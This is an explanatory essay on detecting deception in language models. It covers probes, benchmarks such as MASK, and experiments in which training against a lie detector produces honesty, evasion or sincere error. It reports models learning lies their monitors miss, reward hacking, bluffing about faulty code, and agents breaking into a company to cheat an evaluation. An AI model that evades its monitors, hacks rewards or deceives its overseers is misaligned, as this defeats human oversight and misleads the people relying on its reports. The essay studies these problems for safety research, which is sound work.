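A tester needs responses known to be deceptive to measure a detector's hit rate, and responses known to be honest to measure its false-alarm rate. In experiments with people, researchers usually know which responses are which because they told the speaker to lie or saw what she did. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that nobody yet has enough clear examples of the deception that matters most in AI systems. They call it *strategic deception*, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

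Some misleading behaviour comes from instinct or habit, and a lie detector that works on it may not work on strategic deception. An opossum that plays dead fools predators by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be acting out of habit. To show that it is trying to mislead Alice, researchers would have to vary what she seems to know and check whether its answers change accordingly.

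Many test cases also ask the model to play a part. In one scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty test, the model is a secret service agent who must tell the president whether a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its response like a novel, describing the agent's posture and steady voice. The model may not be lying here, just as an actor who says false lines on stage isn't lying to the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer.

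A prompt may even change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim, whereas after the MASK scenarios, telling it to stop role-playing was nearly always enough. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, its claim to be Qwen was a sincere mistake, and a tester who labelled it a lie would mark down a probe that correctly treated it as sincere.

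The uncertainty is greater with language models than with animals because researchers usually know what an animal wants. If a dog ignores a bowl of food, they can infer that it hasn't noticed the bowl. They have to guess at both a language model's beliefs and its goals, and in ordinary conversation the model takes few actions that could contradict its words.

*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2025), gives a similar warning about claims that AI systems scheme against their developers. It compares these claims with research from the 1960s and 1970s that seemed to show apes learning language. Much of the excitement about that research ended when the psychologist Herbert Terrace analysed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see. The paper argues that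 research on scheming also relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions and uses words such as "pretending". In a famous story, GPT-4 deceived a worker into solving a test meant to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested hiring the worker and had operated the website for the model. In experiments on deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers, so the models may just have been following instructions.

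The criticism from Summerfield and colleagues matters for detectors because a probe learns from labels. If researchers label obedience or role-play as deception, the probe will learn to detect those behaviors and may still get an excellent score. The criticism does not rule out scheming by AI systems.

*Liars' Bench* avoids the question of intention by testing only whether a model says something it believes to be false. Smith and colleagues think that this helps, but the researcher still has to know what the model believes. Researchers can also rely on the *chain of thought*, the working that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes there that it will mislead the user, it is fairly safe to label the answer deceptive. But a detector tested only on such cases may recognise written plans to deceive and miss deception that the model never puts into words.

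Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), at the AI Security Institute, found in *Did you lie?* that many of the specially trained models in earlier tests did not clearly believe the opposite of what they said, so both the good and the bad results of those tests are hard to interpret. They then trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could confirm in the chain of thought and on new tasks. They also tested 31 models, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, on lies told because of a prompt.

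On prompted lies, all four of Cooney and colleagues' detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, the two activation probes and a detector based on the probabilities of the model's words did much worse. Only a judge that read the chain of thought still did well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on truths) of 82%, compared with 54% for people judging strangers. Cooney and colleagues caution that their method of checking beliefs favoured models whose beliefs showed in the chain of thought, as one would expect from Smith and colleagues' argument. They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

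This is the best evidence so far that high scores on staged lies overstate how well probes work. Such scores may still be useful to a company with a narrower aim. If it wants to know when a coding assistant falsely reports that a program works, it can collect examples of that without settling whether the assistant has a strategy. Smith and colleagues agree that specific targets like this may be more manageable, though a detector that met them would not necessarily be reliable against strategic deception.

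### Use by AI laboratories

AI companies now use measurements of models' internal activity in safety work, but more to find cases for people to examine than to decide whether a model lied. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a safety report published with the model) describes its interpretability methods as experimental. They include activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

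Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers possible deliberate underperformance, an investigation of the model's internal states, and results on the MASK honesty benchmark. xAI also uses MASK in its risk management framework, according to Smith and colleagues. Their doubts about role-play apply to MASK results, because a model that treats the scenarios as fiction may behave differently with real users.

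*White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview card, describes an automated system that searched records of the model's training for unusually strong internal features, which are patterns of activation that researchers have matched to concepts. The system found episodes of manipulation and of bypassed security measures. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active when the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. The label is the researchers' interpretation of a pattern, and Summerfield and colleagues would want to know how often the same feature is active during innocent work.

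Honesty in a system card can also refer to behavior that people can check without a probe. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was much less likely than earlier models to leave flaws in code unreported, which anyone can check by testing the code.

Probes have also moved from testing into daily use. Harry Booth writes in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (TIME, November 2026) that Anthropic uses probes to flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user. Such a probe is not necessarily a lie detector, since a truthful answer can also be dangerous.

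Researchers increasingly test probes on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. *SynthDeception* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, presents a dataset of realistic agent tasks in many fields. It also reports that probes trained on an earlier dataset, FIBS, detected deception and sabotage better than leading monitors that saw only the agent's actions. This is more encouraging than the results on conversation, but monitors that also read the agent's written reasoning would be harder to beat.

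Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models get rewards by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent tests would carry more weight. But the work concerns a kind of misbehaviour that now happens without researchers staging it. Goodfire cites a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. Cases like this may eventually supply some of the examples that Smith and colleagues found missing, because an agent's actions are evidence of its beliefs. Researchers would still have to rule out simpler explanations for each case.

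### False statements that a probe would miss

Even a perfect probe would check only whether a model's statements match what it internally represents as true. It would not flag a false statement that the model represents as true, which can happen when the training data contained an error or the facts have changed since training.

A prompt may also cause this. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then called 41 to 89% of that period's false beliefs true, compared with 3 to 6% normally. Truth probes estimate whether a model represents a statement as true, and their readings also moved towards "true". An overseer who relied on those readings would have seen less reason for alarm as the answers got worse.

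Ghosh's other results cast doubt on whether the probes measured the belief behind the answers. Removing the patterns that the probes used weakened the persona's effect by at most 13%, so most of the effect must have reached the answers another way. Ghosh is less sure of this mechanism than of the shift itself. If it is right, a truth probe's readings can change along with a model's answers without measuring what produces them, and a reading of "true" is weak evidence that the model is sincere.

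None of these cases is self-deception as defined for people, because no motivated bias produced the false belief. The false statements would still pass a sincerity check. When an assistant says a program works without having tested it, there is no hidden record of a failure for a probe to find, but running the program would expose the mistake.

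## What training with a lie detector selects for

A lie detector that only flags suspected lies leaves the model unchanged. If developers use its verdicts in training, it affects which answers the model learns to give, much as Trivers thought suspicious listeners had shaped human speakers. His critics doubt this pressure on humans was ever strong, but developers can set its strength when training a language model and measure how the model changes.

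### How far training resembles natural selection

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. In GRPO, a common method, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores them, and an update makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. If a model writes eight answers to a question about a faulty product, and the three that deny the fault score higher than the five that admit it, the model becomes slightly more likely to deny faults in future, even if nobody intended this.

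Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive the strength of this pressure when a model chooses between two verdicts:

expected push towards a verdict = (n − 1) × x(1 − x) × (its advantage in average reward)

Here n is the number of answers in a group and x is the share that currently give the verdict. Like natural selection, training needs variation, so a verdict that the model never gives gets no push. But rare behaviour is at a greater disadvantage in training than in natural selection. In a simple model of natural selection, a useful trait's odds grow by the same factor each generation, however rare it is. In training, by the formula above, the push on a verdict that the model gives 1% of the time is about 25 times weaker than on one it gives half the time, because few groups of answers contain the rare verdict.

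Training also involves no reproduction. Developers repeatedly adjust a single set of parameters, so honest and lying variants don't compete to leave offspring. Each update follows a direction calculated from the scores, whereas mutations arise whether or not they help, so a model may find a high-scoring behavior much faster than a species would evolve a useful one.

Developers also choose the reward, which affects how much a false belief harms the model. An animal that misjudges its own strength gets hurt when it acts on the mistake, but a model's false belief lowers its score only if some rewarded task depends on that belief. The harm from a false belief, c in the payoff model, could therefore be close to zero in training unless developers include tasks that make it larger.

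The result also depends on the starting model, which earlier training has usually made fairly honest. If the model lies in 1% of its answers, a group of eight answers will contain a lie only about 8% of the time, so training will have few lies to reinforce. Honesty may also be more stable than deception in existing models. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that models became more honest the longer they reasoned about dilemmas in which honesty was costly, and suggests that small disturbances dislodge deceptive answers more easily than honest ones. That is a hypothesis about current models, and a large enough reward for lying could still overcome this stability.

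### Training on human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, human judges rate or compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and training reinforces the answers that the reward model scores highly. If the judges overlook a well-hidden error, the answer containing it scores as well as a correct one.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such training makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained models with seven billion parameters, small by 2024 standards, to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then paid 35 freelancers to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, with a bonus for correct judgments. The freelancers had three minutes per answer, and the students had ten minutes per program.

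| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests standing in for a human judge | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

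The models' correctness hardly improved in any of the three rows. In the first row, the judges' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing between two answers. The judges, who were students, spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) have since cast doubt on these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model never saw the stories. Training could therefore reward arguments only for sounding right. When they reran the second setup with complete stories, a newer model and written reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of correctness.

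The shortened stories can't be the whole explanation. When Chandna and colleagues shortened them again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, yet the original pattern did not return. They didn't repeat the human judgments or retrain the models in the other two setups. They accept that human feedback can reward misleading people, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. But the sizes in the table are poor evidence of what ordinary training does.

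It is also unclear whether the trained models were lying. Wen and colleagues tried a type of probe that had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. On their own trained model, it did little better than chance. They took this as a sign that unintended deception differs from deception that researchers build in. Another possible reason is that the model didn't know its answers were wrong, which would make it closer to Dunning's indifferent speaker than to a liar. A model that has seen only the start of a story has no belief about the ending, and a model can write a faulty program without noticing the fault.

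### Cundy and Gleave's experiment

Cundy and Gleave avoided this problem by using DolusChat, their dataset of 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers, whose prompts contain the truth. They set aside 5% of the pairs for the lie detector and 5% for the final test, and trained the model on the rest.

They imagined a company with two kinds of judge. Cheap judges can't recognise the lies and prefer them to the truth. Expensive judges check the facts and reject the lies, but see only the answers that the detector flags as insincere. An undetected lie therefore earned a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. A truthful answer flagged by mistake still earned 1, because an expensive judge would clear it.

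No people took part as judges. A formula converted the rewards into choices between the paired answers, so that an undetected lie beat the truth 73% of the time. (Cundy and Gleave give 5% as the chance that a detected lie beats the truth, but their formula gives 12%.) They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on these choices in two ways:

- **DPO**, or direct preference optimization, makes the chosen answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. The model writes no answers of its own during this training.
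- **GRPO** uses a reward model that has learned from the same choices. The model writes eight answers to each prompt and the reward model scores them, so the model can try answers that are not in the dataset and learn from the results.

The methods had very different effects. With GRPO, more than 85% of the trained model's answers were deceptive when the detector's hit rate was below roughly 70 to 75%, and most of these lies escaped the detector. With more accurate detectors, GRPO produced mostly honest models. With DPO, deception stayed below 25% at realistic hit rates and rose only gradually as the detector got worse. Three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts, show the contrast:

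| Method | Detector's hit rate in training | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Before this training, Llama gave deceptive answers to about 22% of the test questions, often where, according to the prompt, somebody was forcing it to lie or where the lie was harmless. DPO's "under 25%" therefore means the model ended up about as honest as it began, or somewhat more so. The 8% looks like a real improvement, but the detector may not account for all of it, because a preliminary round of training on the chosen answers had already produced a model that seldom lied. GPT-4o judged which answers were deceptive and agreed with human labels 91% of the time, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

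The outcome depended on the detector's accuracy, the amount of exploration, and how strongly training kept the model close to its starting point. GRPO usually subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows as the model's answers become less like those of a reference model, here the fairly honest model from the preliminary round. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while a strong one brought deception close to zero. When it caught about 90%, the penalty made much less difference. Natural selection has no equivalent penalty, since nothing holds a species to its ancestors' habits once a new habit leads to more offspring.

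The hit rate needed to produce honest models may rise as training methods improve. When Cundy and Gleave used a reward model that learned more from the same data, GRPO produced honest models only above a hit rate of about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model. However, larger language models make detectors more accurate, which makes the required hit rate easier to reach. Tests on models with one, three and eight billion parameters showed no clear effect of size on deception, but these results can't be used to predict how a much larger model would behave.

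### Why lying won when truth paid more

Let p be the detector's hit rate, which the payoff model called h. A lie earns −1 if the detector catches it and 2 if not, so its average reward is

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

Truth always gets a reward of 1, while a lie gets 2 − 3p on average, where p is the detector's hit rate. Truth therefore has the higher expected reward whenever p is more than one third. The average reward for a lie is 0.29 at a hit rate of 57%, −0.10 at 70% and −0.85 at 95%. By this calculation, training should have strongly favored truth at every hit rate in the experiment, yet GRPO still produced deceptive models at hit rates near 70%.

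This is because p is an average over the lies in the dataset, and the model was free to tell other lies. Suppose three quarters of the dataset's lies are of a kind the detector catches 90% of the time, and the rest are of a kind it catches 10% of the time. Its overall hit rate is 70%. But the average reward is −0.7 for an easily caught lie, 1 for the truth and 1.7 for a lie that is hard to catch. Training reinforces the hard-to-catch lies, and as the model tells more of them, the detector's real hit rate falls towards 10%. Lying then gets a higher average reward than telling the truth, even though the detector and the rewards haven't changed.

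Under DPO, the model had much less opportunity to make this shift because it learned from only one fixed pair of answers per question. A very accurate detector made the shift hard even under GRPO. Of the 58,500 lies in the training data, a detector with a 70% hit rate misses about 17,500, while one with a 95% hit rate misses about 2,900, which leaves the reward model few examples for learning which lies succeed. Cundy and Gleave doubt that this fully explains the effect, since deception rose far more sharply than the reward model's ability to recognise undetected lies.

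*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) provides a good test of this explanation. The researchers trained a small model on programming problems where it could get full marks by cheating, and penalized it when a monitor flagged the cheating. Some monitors were probes or other language models. Others were artificial, and they made these by taking the correct verdicts and reversing some at random. Random errors have no pattern for the model to exploit, so an artificial monitor's hit rate stays constant.

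Most runs with the real monitors still ended in cheating. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. With the 90% monitor, Wong and colleagues calculated that cheating earned about 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, and the training results matched what such comparisons predicted. So the simple calculation works reasonably well if the hit rate is fixed. A detector's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work during training, which depends on its hit rate for the answers the model gives later.

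The average reward for honesty can also change during training. Bottman and Oblomkov asked models whether a program was faulty. The answer "correct" earned a fixed reward without any check, so a model could safely bluff when the program was faulty. Reporting the fault earned more, but only if the model gave an example that made the program fail. Suppose the bluff earns 1, a working example earns 1.2, and the model finds one 77% of the time. Honesty then earns 0.92 on average, less than the bluff. But practice may raise the success rate above 83%, and then honesty earns more.

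Honesty survives if that improvement comes before bluffing has replaced the honest attempts. On a set of logic puzzles with the same structure, honest attempts initially earned 95% as much reward as bluffing. All four models became less honest at first and then recovered, giving the honest verdict on 68 to 85% of the puzzles where bluffing was possible. In four comparison runs, the reward came at random, at the starting success rate, so improvement brought no extra reward. All four of these runs ended in bluffing.

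The order of the rewards mattered too. On harder puzzles, some models trained first with a generous reward for honesty and then with a smaller one. They stayed at least 67% honest, while models trained with the smaller reward from the start fell to between 4 and 15%. But a very generous reward led two programming models to report faults in about half of the correct programs. All these experiments used a fact check instead of a lie detector, but they show that the same final reward can produce an honest model or a bluffing one, depending on what the model has already learned.

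False alarms can also make lying more rewarding than telling the truth. Cundy and Gleave ran a variant of their experiment without the expensive judge, so that a truthful answer also earned −1 if the detector flagged it. With a false-alarm rate of f, truth then earns 1 − 2f on average. If the detector were as poor as the strangers who watch recordings, with a hit rate of 47% and a false-alarm rate of 39%, truth would earn 0.22 and lies 0.59. If someone checked the flagged answers and cleared the honest ones, truth would earn 1 and lies still 0.59. Weak detection can therefore favour honesty, at least until the model adapts, if accusations lead to a fact check instead of immediate punishment.

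### Honesty, evasion or sincere error

A better detector could affect a model that is rewarded for false answers in three ways. The model could become honest, learn to tell lies that the detector misses (evasion), or come to represent its false answers as true and so give them sincerely. This last outcome, sincere error, would be the nearest thing in a machine to adaptive self-deception, especially if it came from a bias in how the model sought or interpreted evidence.

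The rewards from Cundy and Gleave's experiment can be extended to all three. Suppose the detector flags 95% of ordinary lies, 5% of evasive lies and 1% of sincere errors, and an expensive judge checks every flagged answer. The last column adds a fact check on a random half of all answers.

| Kind of answer | Average reward, detector only | Average reward, half of all answers also checked |
|---|---|---|
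| Truth | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary lie | −0.85 | −0.93 |
| Evasive lie | 1.85 | 0.43 |
| Sincere error | 1.97 | 0.49 |

With the detector alone, evasion and sincere error get almost the same reward, and both get far more than the truth. A perfect detector would remove the reward for evasion but not for sincere error. The truth gets the highest reward only if answers are also fact-checked, and if the detector misses the falsehood entirely, random checks have to cover more than a third of all answers.

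Developers are unlikely to want that many checks. Cundy and Gleave give an example where one answer in ten is a lie and the company can afford to check 18,000 of 120,000 answers, including those it needs to build the detector. If it checks answers at random, it catches 15% of the lies, and the average reward for a lie is still about 1.5. If it uses a detector with an 80% hit rate to choose which answers to check, the average reward falls to −0.4. This saving is the main reason for training with a detector, and it lasts only while the model's falsehoods are the kind the detector can recognise.

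In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, training with a lie detector produced both honesty and evasion. Wong and colleagues, who tested models on medical advice and biographies, also found that models learned to evade their monitors, though better-designed monitors sometimes kept bad behaviour at the level it had before training.

No experiment has yet shown that a detector causes sincere error. Cundy and Gleave's experiment could hardly have shown this, because their detector read the activations of the original model, not those of the model being trained. The detector would have scored the same words the same way whether or not the model being trained believed them, so believing a false answer would not have helped that model avoid detection.

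Other experiments suggest that models trained to give false answers still represent the truth. After honesty collapsed on the easier logic puzzles, a probe that Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted before training could still read the correct answer from the model's activations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a model that learned from rewards to answer falsely and did so on every test of one kind. Truth probes fitted only to compliant behaviour scored near zero on this model because they ranked false statements above true ones. An overseer with only those probes might have concluded that the model believed its falsehoods. Probes fitted to a mixture of compliant and deceptive behaviour separated true from false perfectly.

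These results count against the idea that rewarding false answers is enough to make a model believe them. They don't show what would happen if the reward also depended on a reading of the model's beliefs, which is the condition Trivers had in mind. A model trained this way might still keep accurate beliefs if it needed them for other rewarded tasks, as Pinker's thermometer argument implies. Evading the detector might also require a smaller change to the model than adopting a false belief, though nobody has compared the two.

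The closest thing to evidence of self-deception comes from models' written reasoning. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that as training rewarded models for violating the principles they were supposed to follow, their reasoning increasingly justified the violations. The models' reasoning resembles that of the owner who finds reasons never to climb into her loft. Another language model, given the principles, rated each piece of reasoning on a scale from genuine to fully motivated. But a liar can also write down excuses, so motivated reasoning doesn't establish that the model holds a false belief.

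An overseer who sees only that the alarms have stopped cannot tell whether training has produced honesty, evasion or sincere error. Fact checks would separate honesty from the other two. A second detector might then expose evasion. Many of the lies that escaped Cundy and Gleave's detector still scored higher than truthful answers, so a stricter threshold would have caught them, though with more false alarms. If the answers are false and no detector flags them, the explanation could be sincere error or a form of evasion that works on all the detectors.

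### Detectors kept for evaluation

Developers can avoid teaching a model to evade a detector by keeping the detector out of training and using it only to test the finished model. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) shows why this helps, using invented numbers. Suppose 10% of the models a company trains are trustworthy, and a test passes 90% of the trustworthy models and 10% of the others. Of 1,000 models, 90 trustworthy and 90 untrustworthy ones would pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being trustworthy. If the company instead trains its models to pass the test, and an untrustworthy model can learn to do so with a small change, nearly all of them will pass, and a model that passes will have only about a 10% chance of being trustworthy.

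If the company tests only at the end, it must train between five and six models on average to get one that passes, because only 18% do. This approach depends on having training methods that sometimes produce trustworthy models. If only 1% of models are trustworthy and they are twice as likely as the others to pass, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being trustworthy. The attempts also aren't really independent, since one company's methods probably share the same weaknesses.

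A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that keeping the test out of training is not always better. The odds that a passing model is trustworthy equal the odds before the test multiplied by how many times more often trustworthy models pass than untrustworthy ones. Training on the test usually makes it less informative, but may also make more of the models trustworthy. In MacDermott's example, if training on the test raised the share of trustworthy models from 10% to 60% but left the test useless, a finished model would have a 60% chance of being trustworthy, compared with 50% if the test were kept out of training. Cundy and Gleave's results show that both effects are possible. Training with an accurate detector left models honest, while training with a weaker one produced models that lied and passed.

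Discarding the models that fail the test is also selection. In one respect it is closer to natural selection than GRPO is, because the variation arises without regard to the test. Evasion has little chance to develop in a few rounds. But if a company spent hundreds of rounds adjusting its methods according to which models had passed, it would gradually produce models that pass, whether or not they were honest. MacDermott accepts that developers can overfit their models to a test in this way, but says it is a much smaller problem in practice than training on the test directly.

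Researchers already use probes in training. *Features as Rewards* (2026), for example, uses them to grade a model's corrections and retractions of invented facts. Cundy and Gleave recommend that developers who train with a lie detector use one that catches more than 90% of lies in the relevant kinds of answer, limit exploration, and keep the model close to a trusted honest model. They also recommend a separate monitor, not used in training, to check whether the model has adapted to the detector.
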